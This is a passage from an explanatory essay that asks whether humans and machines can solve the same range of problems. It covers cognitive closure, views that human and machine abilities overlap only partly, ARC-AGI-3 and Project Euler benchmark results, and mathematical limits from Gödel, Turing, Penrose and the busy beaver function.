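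Shortening a search saves time but does not in itself provide a new concept. John Napier found long multiplications tedious, so in 1614 he introduced logarithms, which replaced multiplication with addition. Mathematicians already understood multiplication, so logarithms are evidence only that notation can shorten a problem.

The history of equations is stronger evidence against closure. Mathematicians had found formulas for solving equations in which the highest power of the unknown is two, three or four, but repeatedly failed to find one for the fifth power. They made progress by studying the ways of rearranging the solutions instead of looking for the solutions themselves. This approach grew into group theory, which explains why no general formula of the kind they had wanted can exist. People could now think about something for which earlier mathematicians had no concept, even though human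 brains had not changed.

A defender of closure can reply that such a record is bound to look encouraging, because it contains only concepts that people managed to form. People also have to use the same kind of mind to invent the notation and read the instruments. A bigger telescope can show an astronomer new objects, but it will not give her the concepts she lacks to make sense of them.

The dispute depends largely on whether the procedures at a mind's disposal, in McGinn's definition, include writing, instruments and centuries of teaching. If they include only what one untaught person can do, people are probably closed to most of modern mathematics, and machines would have a low standard to exceed. If they include everything people can invent, closure is a much more interesting claim, but nobody has produced an uncontroversial example of it.

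### Closed or only too long

Suppose a machine proves a famous conjecture with a formal proof a billion lines long, and an independent program confirms every line. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need almost 32 years to finish. A thousand mathematicians could divide up the proof and finish in about twelve days, but each would have read only a thousandth of it, and perhaps none of them could say why the conjecture is true.

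The mathematicians might be unable to understand the proof only because it is so long. In that case, more time and better notation should help. They might find that forty million lines repeat the same argument, replace them with one general result, and keep shortening the proof until a specialist could learn it in a few months. The proof would then have been too long, but not beyond their understanding. If they failed to shorten it because no shorter proof exists, they would learn something about the conjecture rather than about human minds.

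A problem that a mind cannot solve may still have a very short solution. An armadillo could not understand "2 + 3 = 5" even if it had a century to try, though the equation has only five symbols. McGinn seems to think consciousness is such a problem. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery Mysterianism* reports his view that consciousness is not very hard from an engineering point of view. He considers language more complicated, although people find it easier to understand.

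To test for closure, the mathematicians should therefore study a short passage, perhaps twenty lines defining a new kind of object that the machine uses throughout the proof. They could then try exercises, such as judging which of two unfamiliar statements about the objects is true. If their scores improve with practice or a better teacher, they are beginning to grasp the concept. If able people are still guessing after years of trying several notations, while machines of different designs learn the concept from the same lessons, closure becomes a serious possibility.

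The exercises would need a time limit, because otherwise a patient person could get some of the answers by applying the definition step by step and pass without understanding anything. But then someone could fail merely for being slow. Part of what people call understanding is the ability to see a result without going through every step, so in mathematics the border between a closed problem and a long one may not be sharp.

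### Recognising a closed problem from inside

Even a long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that humans can never solve it. McGinn himself calls the long history of failure on consciousness "scarcely conclusive". In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had identified elements in the Sun from the dark lines in its spectrum.

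*The limits of thought and the mind-body problem*, a discussion of McGinn's proposal, considers whether people could identify the limits of their own thinking and set aside the problems beyond them. McGinn can say that a theory is out of reach without having to understand it, because he describes the missing property only by its role, as whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. But to establish that people will never grasp that property, he would need a complete account of how they form concepts, including by methods nobody has invented yet, and neither he nor Chomsky has one.

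Another mind could supply evidence that people cannot get by studying themselves. A woman who has been blind from birth can find out that sighted people perceive something she does not. She numbers twenty apples of the same size, asks several people separately which are red, and finds that their answers agree. A machine could put everyone in her position if it repeatedly predicted some phenomenon correctly, using a theory that it could teach to other machines but not to any person.

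This would be good evidence that people lacked something the machine had, but it would not prove permanent closure. The blind woman can learn the physics of light and buy a device that tells her the colour of an apple. The machine's explanations might be bad, or its theory might need a notation that somebody will invent in fifty years. Questions that people cannot pose would be harder still to recognise. A machine would have to raise them, and people could tell them from nonsense only if the answers led to something they could check.

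## The view that neither range contains the other

Philosophers who think some problems are beyond human ability often compare people with animals that cannot do arithmetic or form the idea of an electron. But animals can do things that people cannot. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives the example of squirrels, which can remember for years where they put several thousand acorns. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence consists of many abilities and every kind of mind is strong in some and weak in others. If that is also true of machines, people and machines will each solve problems that the other cannot. "Human range" here means the problems people can solve at a given date, together if necessary but without the machines they are being compared with.

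### Many abilities instead of one scale

Kelly objects to drawing intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at one end, geniuses further up and superhuman machines beyond them. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on such a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that adding up weighted scores for different kinds of task would not help, because an equally plausible set of weights might reverse the result. Suppose a machine scores 95 on written puzzles and 20 on handling objects, while a person scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the person leads by 65 to 57.5. If puzzles count three times as much as objects, the machine leads by about 76 to 63.

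Comparing ranges doesn't require weights, because it depends only on which problems each side can solve. Only machines can solve a problem that requires a puzzle score of 90 and hardly any handling of objects, while only humans can solve one that requires 30 on puzzles and 60 on objects, such as clearing a table. Neither can solve a problem that requires 90 and 60 alone, but they may solve it together by dividing the work. Kelly expects some of the hardest problems in business and science to be like this.

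In the example, if engineers raise the machine's score for handling objects from 20 to 70, there are no longer any problems that only people can solve, although there are still two abilities. Having many abilities makes it possible for neither range to contain the other, but the argument doesn't show that this will last, which would require something to keep machines behind people in at least one ability.

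Kelly answers that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, will do each thing less well than a specialist. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem, and doubt that one system asked both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either.

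This may well be true of a single machine. But the machine range includes whatever *some* machine can solve, and engineers can build as many specialized machines as they like. Kelly points out that industrial machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, although no one machine beats an average person at everything. If the same happened with thinking, the machine range would contain the human range even if no single machine's range did. A program that passed each problem to the right specialized machine would look like one machine to its user. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that some models already work this way internally, by sending different questions to different parts of the network.

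Kelly also argues from hardware. Real computers lack the unlimited time and memory that universality assumes, so he infers that very human-like thinking can only run on very human-like tissue. Even if he is right, a machine does not have to think like a person to solve a problem that people can solve. For his argument to show that only humans can solve some problem, every other way of solving it would have to be too slow, and he does not identify such a problem.

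### Chollet on surroundings

In 2017, François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC series of tests, gave a different reason for rejecting a single scale. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes a summary from Chollet's essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", in which Chollet says that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he thinks the environment is what currently limits human intelligence.

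On this view, what a mind can do depends on where it is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply would also fail, and a self-driving car cannot enter a chess tournament. Calling the car stupid for that reason would be as unfair as faulting people for echolocating worse than dolphins.

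Chollet's account explains why people and machines have been good at different things, but it gives little reason to expect this to continue. Engineers can change a machine's environment by connecting it to a library, a laboratory or a pair of mechanical hands. If the environment is the main limit on which problems a machine can solve, a better environment should widen that range.

Chollet also argued from history, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reprints. He concluded that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions that have lived has done so. By the same reasoning, someone in 1900 could have concluded that nobody could build an aeroplane. And since Chollet locates most human intelligence in civilisation, the failure of lone brains is weak evidence about what thousands of engineers could do with civilisation's help.

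### What people find easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that tasks people find easy, such as walking, can be much harder for computers than tasks people find difficult, such as chess. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which refined the abilities that survival depends on until people could use them without noticing how complicated they are. Chess was never essential to survival, so people are poor at it and notice the effort. Simon had noticed much the same thing when he found professors easier to automate than bulldozer operators.

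Moravec's observation helps predict which abilities machines will acquire late, but it doesn't imply that they will never acquire them. Conversation is a large exception to it. Most people find it easy, and for decades it was very hard for machines, but language models now manage it. This is probably because people have written an enormous amount of text that a network can learn from, while hardly anyone records how firmly they grip an egg. If so, a task's difficulty for machines depends on the available data as well as on how long ago the human ability evolved.

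Defenders of the crossing view still draw their most familiar examples from physical work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the paper on specialisation, said in December 2025 that robots still couldn't do what any cat can do. This is an expert's remark rather than a measurement. Robots' physical ability could be measured with the Coffee Test, which Goldfeder and colleagues credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a machine must make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Most adults would pass.

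### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

LeCun made his remark about cats while arguing that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"...*, he called the apparent generality of human minds an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues apply this to Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest player ever, and conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

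Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the human brain is approximately a Turing machine and could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

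Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The same is true of machines. A hundred yes-or-no questions, for example, have about 10^30 possible sets of answers. Most rules that assign a yes or a no to every set have no description shorter than a table with an entry for each set, and no person or computer could store that table. People and machines each handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, which leaves open whether the two fractions are the same, overlap, or one contains the other.

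The paper on specialisation draws human and machine tasks as overlapping regions, but it does not predict that each region will always include tasks the other lacks. The system it proposes could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks outside the human range. If such a system were built, no human-only tasks would remain. The paper rejects the idea that the human range is a natural endpoint for machines, but this does not imply that machines will never cover that range.

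### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes tests of machine reasoning. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve every game, as the designers intended, so the test can reveal problems that only humans can solve but cannot reveal any that only machines can solve.

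In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the program that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

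A person playing in the standard harness would forget all his thoughts after each move, except for what he had written on a notepad. In OpenAI's harness he would keep his train of thought, as human players do. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that it solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in OpenAI's harness than in the standard one. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.

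The standard score is the fair way to compare models from different companies. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a standard score of 7.8 per cent. TNW admits that it had compared this with Astra's 99.9, which made the improvement look larger than it was. For comparing the human and machine ranges, however, the higher score is more relevant, because a model with a memory is also a machine. This holds as long as the harness contains no hints about the games. If programmers built in what they knew about the rules, people would have solved part of the problem in advance, which was Dreyfus's complaint about the logic program.

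A model's failure with one set of tools is poor evidence of a limit. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level on the public leaderboard. Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. Strands Agents, which makes software tools of this kind, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 per cent officially. Strands Agents measured the higher score itself, and nobody independent appears to have confirmed it.

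According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the games' levels. These games had been among the clearest examples of things people could do and machines couldn't, but with its memory intact, Astra could finish almost all of them.

### The Project Euler study

If machines and people have different strengths, they may also find different problems hard. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested in 2025 that people search for proofs more slowly than machines but are better at ruling out hopeless approaches. Machines would then easily outperform people on short problems but do worse on long ones.

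Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested a version of this idea. Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical puzzles, each with a single number as its answer. Solvers usually need an idea and then a program to carry it out. The site records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right number. Holmes and Schmitt used 50 puzzles, published between May 2025 and April 2026, and 3,840 attempts by language models in 26 configurations. They analysed 25 of these, leaving out one that had tried only seven of the hardest puzzles. As the human time for a puzzle, they took an average of the five fastest solvers. They measured machine effort by the number of tokens a model generated per correct answer, including the tokens it spent on failed attempts. They then fitted the formula

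machine effort = a × (human time)^b.

The exponent b measures how quickly the machine's effort grows as puzzles take people longer. If b is more than 1, as Gowers expected, a puzzle that takes people ten times as long requires more than ten times the effort from the machine. For 20 of the 25 configurations, b was below 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it was 0.644, so a puzzle that took people ten times as long required only about 4.4 times the effort from the model. In the five exceptions, the model ran inside a more elaborate program, which might for instance break the problem into parts or try again after a failure.

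The result is less favourable to machines than it looks. Holmes and Schmitt could calculate b only from puzzles that a model solved in at least half of its attempts, which excluded the puzzles it failed more often. They also suggest that models waste tokens checking answers to easy puzzles. Suppose an easy puzzle needs 1,000 tokens and a hard one 100,000, and the model adds 10,000 tokens of checking to each. The hard puzzle needs a hundred times as many tokens, but the model uses only ten times as many. Models also write programs much faster than people do, which could hide slower progress on the mathematical idea.

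Unreliability held the models back. Their success rate fell by roughly half with each fixed increase in the time people needed to solve a puzzle, about four hours for GPT-5.4. By that formula, GPT-5.4 would solve a four-hour puzzle in one attempt out of two, an eight-hour puzzle in one out of four, and a twelve-hour puzzle in one out of eight. Some puzzles that people had solved were too hard for the models.

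A puzzle may be within a model's range even if the model solves it only one time in four. If ten attempts were independent, a model with that success rate would solve the eight-hour puzzle at least once about 94 per cent of the time, and the site confirms the correct number when it is submitted. Human solvers can also submit wrong answers until they get it right. But repetition will not help if every attempt fails for lack of the same idea. The hardest puzzles may be like this, since Holmes and Schmitt suspect that models are better at choosing among known techniques than at inventing new ones.

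The human lead also shrank quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, had an even chance of solving puzzles that took the five fastest people an average of about five minutes. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had an even chance on puzzles that took over four hours by the same measure. These times depend heavily on which people are counted. Averaging the fifty fastest solvers raises GPT-5.4's figure to 107 hours, partly because some of them started days late. Some of the recent solvers may also have had help from AI.

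### Whether the crossing will last

Problems that only machines can solve are easy to find. Kelly's search engine holds every word of six billion web pages. The world's population could in theory memorise about a page each, but nobody could then find the person with the right page in under a second. In the spring of 2026, humans could solve Project Euler puzzles that every model failed, though newer models may since have solved some of them.

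The main weakness of the view is that its examples of problems only people can solve keep disappearing. Its examples of problems only machines can solve tend to last, since people are not going to start memorising web pages. Machines took forty years to catch up with people at chess, but much less time on ARC-AGI-3. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI reported that its own tools had tripled Sol's low scores, and Astra's near-perfect result came out on 3 September. If this continued until no human-only problems remained, the machine range would contain the human one, and the partial overlap this view describes would have been temporary.

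Defenders can reply that when machines saturate a test, they have covered only the problems in that test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assumptions about other types. They are equally cautious about failure, because a very capable system may still make mistakes that look absurd to people. A person who scores well on verbal puzzles may also have other abilities, but nobody can assume that a machine with the same score has them.

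This reply is correct, but it would be equally correct after machines had passed a thousand tests, so it cannot by itself show that any human-only problems are left. The tests passed so far are also not a fair sample, because researchers pick problems that people can solve and current machines cannot, then look for others when machines catch up. The difficulty of finding new ones would be more informative. If each new test takes longer to devise and machines pass it sooner, the supply is probably running out. Even then, researchers prefer tests that a computer can score, so problems like the sick-leave policy could remain human-only for years without appearing in the results.

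### Whether current systems already have general intelligence

In their 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks credit current language models with general intelligence. Johnson explains their case in an article for the University of California, where all four work. They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, and a 2025 experiment found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The middle level requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. They say the best models meet both levels. The top level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make either.

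Chen and his co-authors judge general intelligence by what one person can do. Nobody masters every subject, so they do not require a machine to. They also deny that a body is necessary, since Stephen Hawking interacted with others almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. These are sensible points about the word "intelligence", but they do not make the ranges equal. A surgeon and a translator both have general intelligence, and each solves problems the other cannot. Similarly, a machine without a body could be intelligent and still be unable to make a cup of coffee. Chen and his co-authors can therefore be right about intelligence even if neither range contains the other.

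Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the *Nature* authors have weakened the definition of AGI. The term originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they think high scores on well-known tests are poor evidence of that, partly because developers train models for the tests. They add that models can perform only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but the studies they cite for this date from 2023, before any of the models in the Project Euler study existed. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that gain depends on how firms use machines as well as on what machines can do. OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's best model for using a computer is no better as evidence about jobs, because it compares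 Astra with other models rather than with office workers.

Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about whether human intelligence is general, but both agreed with the critics that machines had not caught up with people. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis, speaking at Davos in January 2026, called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. LeCun also denied that language models were a path to it.

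Quattrociocchi and colleagues' most useful evidence about range is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement or lowered their confidence, while the models tended to give a firm answer, even when told the matter was uncertain. Both did about equally well at giving the right label. If the problem also includes recognising when there is not enough evidence for a label, the people could do something that those models could not, although developers could try to train later models to do it.

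## What mathematics proves about the limits of humans and machines

Mathematically proven limits are permanent, unlike a model's failure at a game, which a new harness can fix within weeks. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve certain problems, even with unlimited time and memory. Some philosophers use these proofs to argue that machines will always fall short of people, but that follows only if people can solve those problems. "Human range" here means what people could solve in principle, until the discussion turns to feasibility.

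### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts upwards from 1 and stops at the first number divisible by both 7 and 11 will stop at 77. Another program might check the even numbers greater than 2 in order and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true, that program will run for ever, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

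The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no program can do this. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use H to build a second program, D, which takes the text of a program as input and runs H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops.

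D can be given its own text as input. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The proof shows that no single method works for every program. People and machines can still settle many particular cases, such as the program that stops at 77. The proof also applies to anyone who works by fixed rules, because a machine could follow the same rules. People could escape this limit only if they can do something in mathematics that no set of rules captures.

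### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Suppose a more cautious program, A, stops only when it has established that another program will run for ever, and is never wrong. Otherwise it keeps running. Let A\* be the program that takes a program's text and uses A to check whether that program runs for ever when given its own text. If A\* is given its own text and stops, then A has established that A\* never stops on that text, which is false. Since A is never wrong, A\* must run for ever on its own text. A cannot establish this, but anyone who knows that A is never wrong can see that it is true.

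In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman describes a result of this kind as very close to a generalised form of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules stated so exactly that a program could check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Raatikainen explains in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that the usual modern version of the theorem includes an improvement by J. Barkley Rosser. In that version, for every consistent formal system that contains elementary arithmetic, there is some statement the system can neither prove nor refute.

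Gödel constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "This statement has no proof in the system." If the system proved the statement, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts the statement, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, which makes the statement true. Gödel's second theorem shows that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

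A mathematical truth that one system cannot prove can be proved in another. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic, whose consistency is provable in a stronger system called second-order arithmetic. The consistency of that system is provable in third-order arithmetic, and so on. So each system leaves some truth unproved, but the theorem does not identify a truth that every system leaves unproved. Many people take the theorem to mean that nobody can ever prove certain mathematical truths, which Feferman (2006), in *Provenly Unprovable*, counts as a misconception. The theorem applies equally to people, since a mathematician who accepted only what follows from the Peano axioms could not prove their consistency either.

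### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued from Gödel's theorem that a mind cannot be a machine:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the Gödel statement of that system.
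3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
4. Every such machine therefore fails at something a mind can do, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer can add the missing statement to the machine's axioms, but this creates a new machine with a new Gödel statement, which a person can again see to be true. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel statements automatically follows some rule in doing so, and that rule gives it another Gödel statement. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and he then finds its weak point.

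Turing had already replied that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas thought this did not matter, because he only wanted to show that no single machine is equivalent to a mind. But it matters for comparing ranges, because the machine range includes every problem that at least one machine can solve. Once a person has good reason to accept a Gödel statement, engineers can build a machine that uses the same reason. Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would not identify a mathematical statement that people can prove but no machine can.

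### The problem of consistency

The most common objection concerns the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent. A machine can prove this conditional too, and Feferman notes that even Peano arithmetic is strong enough. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent.

It can be very difficult to tell whether a machine is consistent. Koellner gives the example of a machine that uses Peano arithmetic together with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so anyone who wants to claim its Gödel statement must first solve a problem for which the Clay Institute has offered a million dollars. To win Lucas's game every time, people would need to be able to tell whether any system is consistent. No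 machine can do that, so assuming that people can means assuming what Lucas set out to prove.

Lucas knew of the objection, and of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines. He answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. An inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, but people do not assert everything. He also thought that people must assume they are consistent to think at all. But this assumption may be wrong, and Lucas himself pointed out that the common-sense theory of sets turned out to contain a contradiction. Before anyone noticed it, a mathematician who trusted that theory would have been as confident of its consistency as Lucas was of his own.

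### Penrose's replies

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not establish truth by using "a knowably sound algorithm", meaning one that they could know produces only truths. That conclusion is weaker than Lucas's and much easier to defend, because it allows that people might use an algorithm they cannot know to be sound.

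Penrose (1996) tried to rule out this possibility in an answer to his critics. He accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but said that they can correct them, and that his argument concerned what people can see to be true in principle. If mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, he argued, all the science that depends on it would collapse. He also doubted that evolution had produced an algorithm able to handle subtle questions about infinite sets, because handling such questions had never helped our ancestors survive. He thought evolution had more likely produced a general ability to understand, which he believed could not be a computation.

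The point about mistakes is reasonable, but it describes an ideal mathematician and leaves open whether any person or community comes close to that ideal. The point about evolution is weaker. People's brains did not evolve for chess either, and a general ability to understand could itself be a very complicated computation. Developers already use neural networks whose workings they cannot explain, so people might plausibly run on a program that they cannot certify as sound.

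Penrose also gives a second argument, which does not require anyone to know which system describes them. Let F be a system that contains every method of proof available to people in principle. A mathematician who comes across F can assume "I am F" without knowing whether it is true. On that assumption, F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which adds "I am F" to F. The Gödel statement of F′ is therefore true, although F′ cannot prove it. But she has reached that statement using only her own methods and the assumption, which is all that F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

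Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument more interesting than the earlier one. According to Penrose, Chalmers objected that the argument requires the mathematician to know that her own methods are sound, which nobody can know without contradiction. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if she makes claims only about whether particular computations run forever.

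Logicians have found it hard to state Penrose's argument exactly. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that it needs a notion of truth that can apply to statements about truth. Such notions easily produce paradoxes like "This sentence is false". According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. A version of Penrose's strategy works in one reasonable theory, but only because of a feature the paper calls pathological.

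### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture in 1951. His argument concerns a human mind with unlimited time and memory and no lasting errors. If some machine could prove exactly the same mathematical statements as this mind, the machine would be consistent, because those statements are all true. By Gödel's theorem, there would then be a true statement it could not prove, and the mind could not prove that statement either. Gödel inferred that the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or that some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, or both. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no proof a person could conceive would settle it.

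Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every mathematical problem, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical ability might exist. In that case, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct, and they would mistake their failure to understand themselves for inexhaustible power. Koellner notes that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf later raised the same possibility in a 1967 criticism of Lucas.

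Other logicians have since turned these ideas into theorems. William Reinhardt stated assumptions about truth and about what an ideal mathematician can prove. He showed that they imply Gödel's either-or conclusion but are also consistent with the ideal mathematician being a machine. Timothy Carlson then proved that they are consistent even with the mathematician *knowing* that she is a machine, though she cannot know which one. Koellner concludes that nobody can derive Lucas's result from these assumptions, which seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose relied on.

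If people are equivalent to such a machine, they and the machine could solve the same mathematical problems, as Simon predicted for problems in general, and there would be some truths that neither could prove. Another machine might produce one of these truths because someone happened to add it as an axiom. But people would have no proof to give them a reason to trust this machine over one that produced the opposite statement, so this would arguably not count as solving the problem.

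We can learn little about actual people from these results. Reinhardt's ideal mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, and Koellner points out that most of those truths have more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles. Koellner grants her this knowledge only to give Lucas's argument the best possible chance, and is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Feferman quotes a similar doubt from the logician George Boolos, who thought it far from obvious what it means to say that the human mind is a finite machine.

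Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen that view. He was more impressed that mathematicians find proofs through heuristics, insight and inspiration instead of going through every possible proof in turn, and he thought machines could not share their understanding. But a machine does not have to go through every proof either. Simon's Logic Theorist was already using heuristics in the 1950s. The incompleteness theorems limit which statements a system can prove, but not how quickly or elegantly anyone finds the proofs.

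### The busy beaver

The busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows where these limits begin to affect actual mathematics. It concerns Turing machines that use two symbols and start on a blank tape. Some machines with n internal states eventually stop, and others run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before stopping.

Anyone who knew S(n) could solve the halting problem for all n-state machines by running each one for more than S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. So no program can calculate S(n) for every n. But people can try to find the values one at a time. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and proving the fifth took decades.

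In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was proving that no other five-state machine stops later. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an international online group did this. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many behave alike or differ in ways that do not matter, which left 181,385,789 to examine. Members wrote programs called deciders, each of which could determine whether certain kinds of machine will stop. None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine step by step.

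In spring 2024 a pseudonymous member, mxdys, released a formal proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. The program Coq had checked the proof, which had 181 million cases, too many for anyone to read through. Radó had written in 1963 that finding even S(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later found S(4), but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth value.

The sixth value is much larger. Blanchard and colleagues report that it is greater than 2↑↑↑5. This number equals a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. The number of twos in the tower equals the value of a smaller tower, which contains 65,536 twos. For some six-state machines, nobody knows whether they stop, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that settling the question is mathematically hard. Machines with more states can encode famous problems, and someone has built a 25-state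 machine that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

Beyond some n, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove the value of S(n). Most mathematics can be carried out in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. Researchers have designed a 748-state machine that goes through the proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF could prove the value of S(748), it could prove that this machine never stops, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent ZF cannot do that. Blanchard and colleagues reported in September 2025 that others had reduced the number of states to 636, and that a further reduction to 432 was awaiting verification. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot prove even the value of S(20).

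S(748) still has a definite value. To prove what that value is, people or machines would need axioms stronger than those of ZF and a reason to believe them. Nothing about the busy beaver shows that people are better than machines at finding such reasons, and a machine can use a new axiom as soon as somebody writes it down.

### Problems that take too long

All these theorems allow unlimited time. Computational complexity theory describes how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it is more relevant to what people and machines can solve in practice.

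Suppose a host is choosing from a hundred possible guests, with conditions such as "invite at least one of Ann, Ben and Cara" and "leave out at least one of Dev, Ella and Finn". It is easy to check whether a guest list meets all the conditions, but finding one that does may be hard, because there are 2^100 possible lists, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried 10^18 lists a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. With ten more possible guests, it would need about 41 million years.

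This kind of problem is called satisfiability, and it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Most researchers believe there is no quick way to solve any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

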